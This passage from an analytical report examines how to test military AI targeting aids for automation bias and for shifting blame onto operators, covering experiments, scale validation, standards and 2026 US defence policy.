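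Knowledge of AI also affects automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make analysts trust the marking tool too much. The army could test this by measuring how many of the tool's errors analysts catch before and after the course.

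The participants were members of the public, so the next step was to test people with military training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares officer cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The cadets had a more accurate view of what AI can do and were less susceptible to automation bias, which suggests that trials with civilians may exaggerate how readily soldiers defer to a machine. According to the paper, training in decision-making and AI can reduce the bias. But cadets also differ from the public in age, education and motivation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

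The paper also warns that senior military organisations may decide to rely on a flawed system, which is a separate danger from automation bias. Even careful operators could then be given a tool that they should never have received. Good results from the analysts in a trial therefore don't rule out mistakes by the programme office.

People may also resist advice on moral grounds. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those who received a robot's advice wrote that they had followed it blindly, but few people would admit to that, and some may not notice themselves doing it. Holbrook and colleagues recorded what people did after the robot disagreed, which is better evidence of deference.

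### Time pressure and responsibility in Belgium

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) measured both what people decided and how responsible they felt. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators. In each scenario, they read about the enemies present and the risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure, then decided whether to attack. They had 15 seconds in some blocks and four in others, and worked both with and without AI advice.

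Participants attacked 95.8% of the time when an attack was clearly justified and 1.8% when it was clearly wrong. In the moral dilemmas, where attacking could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops, they attacked 60.3% of the time.

They then rated their responsibility for the decision from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

| Condition | Average responsibility |
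|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small. The AI lowered the average rating by six points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. Time pressure reduced the ratings most clearly in the moral dilemmas, from 73.8 to 70.3.

The researchers had expected participants in a hurry to rely more on the AI and change their decisions accordingly, but they report no effect of either the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked. They don't report how often the AI was wrong or how often participants followed its advice, so the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on it too much. Army testers should record the AI's recommendation beside each decision, so they can tell whether people deferred to the AI or reached the same conclusion themselves.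 The published statistics imply that the analysis of responsibility covered 34 people and the analysis of attacks about 28. The paper does not explain why some of the 36 participants are missing.

Two earlier studies that Salatino and colleagues cite provide better evidence on time pressure and errors. In a luggage-screening task by Rieger and Manzey, participants had either 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect each X-ray. They performed worse with less time, and they agreed with many of the computer's wrong recommendations. In a study by Tatasciore and Loft, people who used automated advice to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions detected fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. These results are a reason to test the marking tool at the shortest decision time analysts will face, as well as at the average.

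The Belgian experiment is still one of the few with military participants to address responsibility directly. Participants felt less responsible when the AI was present, although the researchers reported no change in the rate of attacks. An army that recorded only attacks would have missed this difference. The finding doesn't show moral disengagement, because participants who received advice may have been right to feel that the decision was a little less their own.

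Participants also saw the outcome of each decision before they rated their responsibility. Someone who had just seen a bad result might have wanted to share the blame with the AI.

### Air Force experiments in which AI planned faster

Much of the recent evidence that AI can improve military work comes from the US Air Force. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams spend about two weeks building planning tools, and military staff try them in simulated battles. The Air Force ran three of these experiments in 2025.

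In one Air Force experiment, US and Canadian staff worked through a battle without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that with AI they dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. The AI made about as many errors as people did. Because the battle with AI always came second, practice may account for some of the improvement.

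The second experiment tested AI tools for choosing weapons for known targets. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the tools were as accurate as people and gave recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude said that staff had taken about 16 minutes to produce three plans and AI about eight seconds to produce ten, but that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. According to *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025), the faults were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather.

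That speed creates a responsibility risk. An officer who had to verify 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice the officer would check only a shortlist, but a procedure requiring staff to verify the AI's plans would still make them answerable for checking them all, which nobody could do. Testers should put a subtly faulty plan on the shortlist and see whether officers reject it in the time they have.

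*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, US, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tools reached 97%, and AI could produce plans in under a minute.

Several features of the experiment favoured the AI. Colonel John Ohlund, who led it, said in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training. The participants received about 20 pages of new material and had an hour to solve problems involving air, sea, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company whose tool scored 97% had reformatted the spreadsheets and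 written guidance so that the tool could use them.

The comparison also sets the top result from a group of AI tools against the typical result for people, and the best human crew might have scored far above 48%. The simulation didn't fully include weather, which staff had to introduce by hand, so a high score doesn't show that the tools had overcome the kind of fault Claude described.

The result still has some value despite these problems. In a real war, staff will face unfamiliar problems with too much to read, and a tool that retains every page could help them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that someone can carry out. An army should therefore repeat the comparison with experienced staff and unprepared data, and include a group that uses the tool.

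The Air Force combined several AI tools in another experiment in May 2026. One captain said the team could now complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). The researchers were still analysing the data.

All these results concern speed and the quality of plans. Air Force researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork in the second experiment, but the public accounts don't cover how often officers caught a bad plan, or whether they felt that a plan they chose from the AI's list was their own. Testers could add both measures to the next experiment with little extra work.

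### When to leave the decision to the machine

If an AI makes better decisions than a person, adding the person may make the decisions worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and to beat both when the person was better. The Air Force experiments have since found that AI can outperform staff at producing options, but their published results don't show whether officers improved the AI's best plans or made them worse.

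Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, said in July 2026 that if AI is "doing a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", armed forces should "let the AI do it". According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), his reasons are that a machine is never tired or afraid and that people with weapons sometimes act on emotion. He expects AI to become perfect at deciding which pop-up targets to shoot on a rifle range. He also described flying in an F-16 whose AI seemed to him as good as an experienced pilot in another aircraft.

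Under Kendall's conditions, the Air Force must first be confident that the AI is better, and the AI must outperform people even when they are at their best. He also suggested using intensive simulation to find out whether operators' interventions were necessary.

The Australian results give his argument some support. In the clips with the rifle or the odd camera, cadets decided correctly 61% of the time with clear footage and 49% with blurred footage, which is no better than chance. A vision system that was right 80% of the time would have done better alone. But the researchers chose the camera because unfamiliar objects are hard for both people and AI, so a real system might not have reached 80%. A rifle range is much easier, because someone has decided in advance which targets count as hostile and the system can be trained on all of them.

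The case for removing the operator is strongest when the operator can contribute nothing. Removing the operator's button from the ship's gun that Simpson imagined would eliminate a moral crumple zone without making anyone less safe. The people who authorised the gun and set its limits would still have to answer for what it did, and an army could not use the machine's better average performance as an excuse for failing to name them.

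In the drone example, whether removing the analysts would reduce accuracy depends on the terrain. Over open ground, analysts correct most of the tool's errors, so the army would lose accuracy without them even if the tool were better than an analyst working alone. Kendall compares the person with the machine but does not consider how well the two perform together.

For vehicles under trees, removing the analyst from the team would reduce accuracy only slightly and spare the analyst unfair blame, but it would leave the lorry driver in almost the same danger. About a quarter of the answers are wrong either way, so neither the tool alone nor the team is accurate enough to decide on a strike in those conditions.

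## Showing that a new method is as sound as the established ones

In the Belgian experiment, AI advice lowered people's sense of responsibility by six points on a 200-point scale. This drop is hard to interpret without knowing how much one person's rating varies from day to day, or whether a bad mood would lower it just as much. Engineers can check a new pressure gauge against one that already works. Testers can do something similar with a responsibility scale, although they have no accepted one to compare it with.

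### Why Devitt builds on existing practice

Devitt recommends building new responsibility methods on the best human factors methods already in use. This keeps the new methods aligned with established practice and makes them more useful to defence organisations that have their own ways of testing. CDM-R fits this advice because a tester who can run a critical decision interview only has to learn some extra questions.

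The argument about usefulness is the stronger of the two. The original method's good record doesn't extend to the added questions, but an army could easily trust them because it recognises the old ones.

### What a new measure has to show

Testers may write their own questionnaire when no proven one suits their purpose. *Vetting Custom Scales* (Wojton and Lane, 2018) explains how to defend it. Testers have to establish that it measures what they want it to measure (validity) and does so consistently (reliability), and find out whether it measures one thing or several. Defending a scale of how responsible analysts feel requires five tests.

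| Requirement | Technical name | Plain test |
|---|---|---|
| It covers the concept | Content validity | Do analysts and specialists agree that the statements cover all of what it means to feel responsible, and nothing else? |
| It gives stable results | Reliability | Does an analyst get a similar score a week later if nothing important has changed? |
| It agrees with related measures | Convergent validity | Do analysts with high scores also describe the decisions as their own in interviews? |
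| It differs from unrelated measures | Discriminant validity | Can an analyst be busy or in a bad mood without getting a lower score? |
| It responds to the design | Sensitivity to change | Does the score change when the army changes who decides what? |

The third test is the hardest to carry out. Testers can compare the scale with CDM-R interviews, but these are unproven too, and both methods depend on what analysts are willing to tell a researcher. If analysts exaggerate their sense of duty in both, the results will agree but be wrong. The comparison should therefore also include something analysts do, such as catching errors.

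### A validation plan for the marking tool

Suppose testers draft ten statements for analysts to rate from 1 to 7, such as "the decision to confirm this mark was mine" and "it was up to me to notice if something changed". Experienced analysts review them with specialists in human factors, law and ethics. The reviewers remove "I was comfortable relying on the tool", because it is about trust, and three statements that repeat others. A few analysts then explain the remaining six in their own words, so the testers can find any that people misunderstand.

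The next step needs many more people than the 12 analysts in the main trial. If two measures have a correlation of 0.60 in a sample of 12 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87. With the same correlation in a sample of 100, it runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. The testers therefore recruit 100 analysts and trainees, who all work through the same scenarios with the same screen. Afterwards they complete the new scale, the workload questionnaire NASA-TLX, the trust questionnaire TOAST and a short questionnaire about mood. Interviewers who haven't seen the scores then ask them about their decisions.

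The testers first check whether the six statements belong together. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this, depends on the number of statements *k* and the average correlation *r* between them:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the average correlation is 0.45, alpha is 2.7 / 3.25, or 0.83. This is above the minimum of 0.80 that the HRI Scale Database's *How the guideline works* suggests. But alpha is easy to inflate, because six versions of the same question would correlate almost perfectly while covering very little of the concept.

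Even with an alpha of 0.83, the scale is too imprecise to judge one person. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the typical error in a score is 1.2 × √(1 − 0.83), or about 0.5. An analyst who scores 4.5 could plausibly have a true score from 3.5 to 5.5.

The statements may also fall into two groups, for example if some analysts accept that checking was their job but feel that the tool made the decision. The testers should then report a separate score for each group, because a single average would hide the difference. They should confirm the grouping with new participants, as Wojton and colleagues did for TOAST, since a pattern in one sample may be due to chance.

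The testers next compare the scale with the other measures. Here are two sets of invented results.

| Correlation of the new scale with | The scale is useful | The scale adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility in interviews | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Trust (TOAST) | −0.30 | −0.78 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Mood | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of errors caught over open ground | 0.40 | 0.31 |

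In the first set, analysts who trust the tool more feel somewhat less responsible, as Devitt suspects. But the correlation is weak enough that the two scales could be measuring different things.

In the second set, the new scale is nearly a reverse-scored trust questionnaire. Imperfect reliability limits how strongly two scales can correlate. If TOAST's reliability in this group is 0.85, the limit is √(0.83 × 0.85), or about 0.84, and the observed correlation is close to that in size, at 0.78.

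The developers of the second scale could still point out that it predicts how many errors analysts catch. The right question is whether it predicts this any better than TOAST alone. Suppose TOAST's correlation with errors caught is −0.40. TOAST then accounts for 16% of the variation between analysts (0.40²). With both scales, the share is:

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Here *r*₁ is TOAST's correlation with errors caught, *r*₂ is the new scale's, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two scales. The useful scale raises the share from 16% to about 25%. The other leaves it at 16%, so an army already using TOAST would learn nothing more by adding it.

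Other patterns of correlation would also rule out the scale. A correlation of 0.70 with mood would mean that it mostly measures mood. Correlations near zero with everything, including the interviews, would suggest that it measures nothing in particular. But a scale that didn't predict errors could still be useful if it predicted which analysts later suffered from guilt, although the army would need to follow them for months to find out.

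A week later, everyone comes back. Half get the old screen with new menu colours, and the other half get a screen that keeps each confirmed vehicle in view. Both groups notice a change, but only the second change affects what an analyst can do. If scores in the first group correlate at about 0.80 with those of the week before and the average has hardly changed, the scale is stable. If the average is 4.6 in the first group and 5.3 in the second, a difference of 0.7 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.2, the scale has responded to the design.

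A higher score doesn't prove that the new screen is better, because the "pseudo-choices" that Faas and colleagues warn against could also raise the score. The army should therefore not set its designers a target score.

### Where accepted practice comes from

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing for the US military. DOT&E's *Survey Pre-Testing and Administration in OT&E* (2017) encourages testers to use proven instruments and names NASA-TLX and the System Usability Scale as examples. The office replaced this memo in 2019 with broader guidance on human-system interaction. It also has a repository of validated scales, so testers don't have to write a new questionnaire for every trial. DOT&E's *Survey Design Guidance* asks for the test strategy to state whether each survey is proven or custom-made. A responsibility scale would have to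 be listed as custom-made, and testers would need to plan time to try it out first.

A scale can be accepted without having passed every test above. In the HRI Scale Database, a project by researchers in human-robot interaction, experts rate scales against 13 minimum criteria. NASA-TLX scores 38% and the System Usability Scale only 23%, although both are on the Pentagon's list of examples. A scale earns a point only if the paper that developed or validated it reported the relevant step, so a low rating may reflect incomplete reporting. NASA-TLX also has decades of later research behind it, which a new responsibility scale would lack.

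Military standards for human engineering cover the design of equipment and how developers work. The main American one, MIL-STD-1472, sets criteria for features such as displays and controls. According to *Understanding Human Readiness Levels* by Salazar, See and colleagues, Britain's equivalent guidance on process, JSP 912, requires a project to name a human factors lead and identify users' roles.

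The Human Readiness Levels are a scale that summarizes how ready a system is for people to use. They were designed to fill a gap left by NASA's nine Technology Readiness Levels, which many agencies use. NASA's levels describe how mature a technology is, but people may still be unable to operate a mature technology.

| Level | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identified users' relevant abilities and limits, and the main risks |
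| 2 | Set out how people will use the system, and design principles |
| 3 | Analysed users' needs, based on a proof of concept |
| 4 | Compared interface designs through models and tests of part of the task |
| 5 | Had users evaluate prototypes in realistic simulations |
| 6 | Completed the interface, using high-fidelity simulations |
| 7 | Tested the interface with representative users and real equipment in the field |
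| 8 | Tested and approved the whole system, including its users, in mission operations |
| 9 | Used the system successfully in operations and kept monitoring it |

The marking tool might have a finished algorithm and still be at level 5, because analysts have only tried a prototype in a simulator. In the version Salazar and colleagues describe, developers work out the level by answering 74 yes/no questions. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, approved the scale as a standard in September 2021, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2022).

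The people who developed the scale tested it on past projects that had run into human factors problems, looking for the first question that would have exposed each problem. They also compared their choices with an expert's. These are sensible checks, but most of the people choosing the questions had helped to build the scale. The group also picked cases whose outcome its members already knew, which makes it much easier to find the right question.

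A readiness level is also only as good as the data behind it. Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, points out that the standard defines the levels but not a process for producing the data. *Beyond Technology Readiness*, a paper by the ship-certification body ABS, reports that the US Army has adopted the standard but that nobody has a unified way to measure the levels. The paper does say that the levels should assess operators' responsibilities and decision authority. An army could therefore refuse to move the marking tool to level 8 while analysts remain answerable for errors they can't see under trees, and it wouldn't have to change the scale to do so.

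### A proposed standard for testing people and AI together

On 4 August 2025, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the American professional body that produced the readiness standard, proposed a more directly relevant standard, Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation, or HAISTE (HFES, *Proposed Standard*, 2025). A working group of 12 people from the Department of Defense, industry and universities, some of them from outside the United States, began work on it in October 2024.

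The group wants tests to cover how the AI behaves, whether people can achieve their goals with it, whether they notice and handle its errors, and whether its presence changes human performance in unintended ways. The planned contents include types of human-AI error, the conditions a system can handle, requirements for human use, test scenarios, metrics, training and design guidelines. Testing would start early in development and follow the Human Readiness Levels through to deployment and later updates.

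HFES leaves out software security, privacy, legal compliance and tests of the AI alone. It treats testing as an important part of ethical AI, but excludes other ethical issues such as effects on employment and society.

As of late 2026, HFES's *Proposed New Standard* page still lists HAISTE as a proposal, and the society doesn't appear to have published a draft. Even when finished, the standard will only be industry guidance. An army buying a marking tool now can borrow the outline, but can't yet ask a supplier to comply with the standard.

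Much of what testers need to know about responsibility would fit within this scope. One of the group's central questions is whether analysts can catch the tool's errors. HFES also includes effects on human cognition, which could cover an analyst's sense of responsibility, and losing that sense is a plausible example of an unintended change. The section on requirements for human use could state that nobody should be held responsible for an error they can't detect.

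It is harder to decide whether blame falls within the scope. Legal liability is clearly outside it, and a study of whom the public would blame for the lorry driver's death looks more like research on social impact than a test of the team. The army would have to add such a study through its own requirements.

HFES does have opinions on the excluded matters. In comments on US policy, HFES (2025) argued that developers of AI systems must be liable, that people will often be unable to detect an AI's biases, and that users must be told about its known limits. The last point would cover the problem with trees. The society may have kept law out of HAISTE because engineers can agree more easily on how to measure a catch rate than on who should pay damages, but that is a guess.

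### Old methods that miss things and new ones that nobody has proved

Relying on established methods is also risky. The National Academies noted in 2022 that most work on requirements for military decision aids assumes the software performs the same way every time. Systems based on machine learning can fail on data that is only slightly unfamiliar, and operators may suddenly have to take on unplanned work. In Seoul, Conroy (Devitt's current name) said that traditional measures, such as eye tracking and reports of fatigue, need adapting for AI that requires monitoring after deployment.

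However, some failures blamed on the novelty of AI occur because developers skip established methods. The National Academies describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers found out why only by going to the clinics and watching people work, a long-established human factors method that nobody had required.

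An unproven method can produce results that look more reliable than they are. A responsibility score of 5.3 out of 7 looks precise in a test report, and a busy official may not ask how it was measured. But waiting for a perfect measure could delay testing indefinitely. Researchers have studied situation awareness for decades, yet operational testers still had no single standard way to measure it, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023).

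As with CDM-R, the army can use an unproven scale to raise a concern but not to dismiss one. Checking the recordings after a low score takes a few days, but using a high score to dismiss a known problem with woodland could get someone killed.

### Who writes the standards

At the session that Helmer and colleagues held in Seoul, Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, warned that standards for human-centred testing could become political, with people caring less about what the standards contain than about who helped write them. He expects the same to happen inside militaries, and thinks the standards that survive will reflect whichever interest group wins.

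Governments openly compete over standards. In March 2026 slides about its AI programme, the US standards agency lists as one of its aims making the country a "pre-eminent force in the AI technical standards arena" (NIST, 2026). This competition alone might lead another country's army to reject a sound American method, or an ally to adopt a weak one.

The marking tool could cause a smaller version of this contest. The programme office would probably prefer a scale that covers analysts' own decisions but not whether anyone warned them about trees. Analysts might want the reverse, and the supplier might want no scale at all. Harjani's audience had chosen to attend a session on human-centred testing, yet even they were evenly divided on whether such testing involves designing AI systems for operators' wellbeing.

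HFES's rules require it to let anyone with a direct interest take part, seek a balance of interests and prevent any one group from dominating. Its *Procedures for Canvass* (2024) sets out how it gathers evidence of consensus before a standard is approved. These rules can make the process fairer, but participants can still agree on a bad measure, and drone analysts are less likely than suppliers to have time to take part.

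Harjani thinks full agreement between militaries is unrealistic and suggests focusing on standards that are already more widely accepted. Open data would also help. Wojton and colleagues published the data behind TOAST, so a sceptical army can rerun the analysis or repeat the study with its own soldiers. The developers of a responsibility scale could do the same if they remove anything that could identify an analyst.

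## Fitting the tests into the acquisition process and deciding on deployment

Programme managers work through a fixed series of reviews and trials, each with its own budget and deadline, and few will add a separate set of tests for responsibility risks. An army could therefore accept all these methods and never use them. It is more realistic to attach each test to a review or trial that is already planned.

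### Where each test fits

The table shows how the army might do this for the marking tool. The hours are invented estimates.

| Existing event | What to add | Who runs it | Time from operators and officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | Table of who does, controls and answers for each task, with thresholds | Programme office, with a human factors specialist | 24 hours (four analysts and two commanders for half a day) |
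| Developmental test | Tracing errors through the team, timing corrections, and checking whether analysts can predict the tool's errors | Government testers, with the developer | 30 hours (ten analysts for three hours) |
| User trial | Table-top exercise, then simulated strikes followed by interviews | Human factors researchers from outside the chain of command | 128 hours (12 analysts and four commanders for a day) |
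| Operational test | Inserted errors at the end of full shifts, with ratings of workload, trust and felt responsibility | Independent operational testers | 768 hours (40 analysts and eight commanders for two shifts) |
| Legal review of weapons | Check of the duties that the procedures assign, and a blame study with experienced investigators | Military lawyers | 12 hours (six officers for two hours) |
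| Fielding decision | One-page result, with a signature for each remaining risk | The official who approves fielding | None |

The operational test takes up 768 of the 962 hours, but the army would need most of its shifts to test performance anyway. If questionnaires and interviews take an hour per person, they account for about 50 of the 768 hours.

Early tests are cheap and can lead to the most changes. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends involving testers from the start of development and using their measurements to inform the plan for how units will use a system. In that plan, an army decides what analysts are accountable for. By the time of the operational test, the army has usually written the manual and trained the first crews.

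The lawyers should do the legal review after the operational test, or revisit it then. They decide whether the army can use a weapon lawfully, which is a different question from whether an analyst's duty is fair. But if their answer assumes that an analyst verifies every mark, they need to know that analysts catch only one in ten errors under trees.

### Which rules bind and which advise

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is binding Department of Defense policy. Designers of weapons with autonomous functions must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, and the weapons must go through realistic developmental and operational tests. Their screens must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three named senior officials before formal development,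 and again before fielding.

Much of this would not apply to the marking tool. It needs no senior approval because people choose the targets. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it might not apply at all if the drone only films and another unit fires the missile. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act".

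That leaves the advisory February guidebook and the binding manual on operational testing. But under the directive, the Pentagon's operational test office approves test plans for autonomous weapons only in major programmes and those designated for its oversight. If similar limits apply to decision aids, a small software tool could reach analysts without the office reviewing it.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system itself. This would close much of the gap. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions. Either approach would help an analyst only if it covered tools that influence a strike without firing anything.

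The first part of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is a binding directive that covers AI across defence, not just in weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, so testers have someone to report findings to. Australia's government-wide policy on responsible AI excludes the defence portfolio. Devitt and colleagues wrote *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) for Australia's defence science agency. It includes a checklist and a risk matrix, but it is advice rather than official policy.

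Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires both countries to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews through its own policy. Lawyers could disagree about whether a tool that only marks vehicles counts as a "means or method".

| Document | Status | Does it cover the marking tool? |
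|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Perhaps, as part of a larger weapon system |
| US manual on operational testing | Binding | Yes, if the programme falls within its scope |
| US guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Advice | Yes |
| US guidebook on autonomous systems | Advice | No |
| UK JSP 936, part 1 | Binding | Yes |
| Australian method of 2021 | Advice | Yes |
| Article 36 | Binding on the UK and Australia | Arguably |

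None of these documents requires a test for moral crumple zones by name. An army that wants one has to write it into the programme's own requirements and test strategy, so that the contract and the budget commit the supplier and the testers to it.

### The American push for speed in 2026

Binding rules can also change quickly, or a senior official can waive them. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also sets a goal of having the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

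Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department was "blowing up" such barriers, which it now treated as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. US law still requires operational testing of major weapon programmes before full production. The directive and the manual are policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of either.

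In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks such testing, to cut the office's staff from 94 people to 46. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who already oversaw developmental testing of autonomous weapons, now also runs the Barrier Removal Board and has supervised the Pentagon's AI office since August 2025. One person can therefore be responsible for a programme's speed, the quality of its early tests and the waiver of a test that causes delay. This may settle disputes faster, but it leaves fewer people who can object from outside.

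In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. Testers should therefore treat the 2023 text as current but check whether it has been replaced before each decision.

Assurance is also one of the memorandum's four aims. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum named no office for this work and provided no money. The first objection is slightly overstated, because the memorandum directed the defence secretary, acting through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days. The memorandum also defines "controllability" as the ability to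 monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Testers could use this definition to argue for measuring whether analysts can actually correct the tool.

### What government auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) that the Pentagon's AI office faced problems with collaboration and staffing in its work on responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February. By then, the department had reported 378 uses of AI. The individual services do most of the work of assessing these uses, but the office's three staff have little time to help a programme with an unfamiliar test.

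The department's working-level council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations.

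GAO also asked ten military services and agencies about one AI project each. Four said their project had no requirements matching the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects can't represent all 378, but they show that a project can make substantial progress without a responsible-AI requirement that testers could check.

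### A language model in the Iran campaign

GAO describes Maven, a Pentagon project similar to the marking tool, which finds objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to them. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through a Maven platform to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. They cite a later figure of 5,000 in a single day.

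A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 is one every 17 seconds. If ten teams shared the work, each would have about 14 minutes per target at the lower rate and three at the higher. The public accounts don't give the number of reviewers or what they checked, so the pace alone doesn't prove that the review was superficial. An official should ask for this information before describing human review as a safeguard.

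Early in the campaign, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NOTUS does not report that Claude selected the school. But the case illustrates how even a careful reviewer can miss an error by checking a target against the same outdated database used to label it.

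A defence official told NOTUS that operators and their chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. The September guidebook says that machines acting without human control shift responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The two statements are compatible, because the official was speaking about lawful use and the guidebook about safety. Together, though, they leave the user of a decision aid in the weakest position, answerable for its use with no recognised shift of responsibility to those who designed, developed and tested it. "The chain of command" could include the programme office and the official who approved the tool, but an inquiry can easily examine only the analyst's role.

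The official also said that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop, but the 2023 text requires appropriate human judgement and sets out how to approve weapons that select targets themselves. Military leaders had misread the 2012 version in the same way, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

Congress may settle part of this through a Senate defence bill that would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also write some of the testing rules for autonomous weapons into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't define the judgement it requires. A definition could start with a measured catch rate and the time available for each decision.

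### The case for fielding sooner

People who want faster fielding have good arguments. Fielding a tool late can also lead to deaths, among soldiers who lack it and among civilians whom a tired analyst misidentifies without it. Rival armies won't delay their own tools while a questionnaire is perfected. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who want more evaluation, think many old barriers should have been removed sooner.

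The January strategy also calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. This suits AI, which changes too often for a single large trial at the end. An army that watches 40 analysts use a tool in monthly exercises may learn more than one that spends two years perfecting a test.

The example shows how many errors a delay could cause. Suppose the user trial found that analysts correctly classify 94% of vehicles on open ground without the tool, and that the team correctly classifies 98.4% with it. For every 10,000 vehicles, that is 600 errors without the tool and 160 with it. If the army withheld the tool everywhere for nine months while engineers added a sensor for woodland, it would accept 440 more errors per 10,000 vehicles on open ground, with no benefit there.

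The need for speed is a weaker reason to skip tests that take only hours. Checking who answers for each task takes an afternoon, and timing a correction can be automated. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that operators will bypass a system whose failures nobody has mapped. In that case, the army gains little from fielding the tool quickly.

Evidence about the strategy's own results is missing. The strategy called for first demonstrations of seven priority projects within six months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and had not reported on the projects' status by August.

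### The marking tool's result on one page

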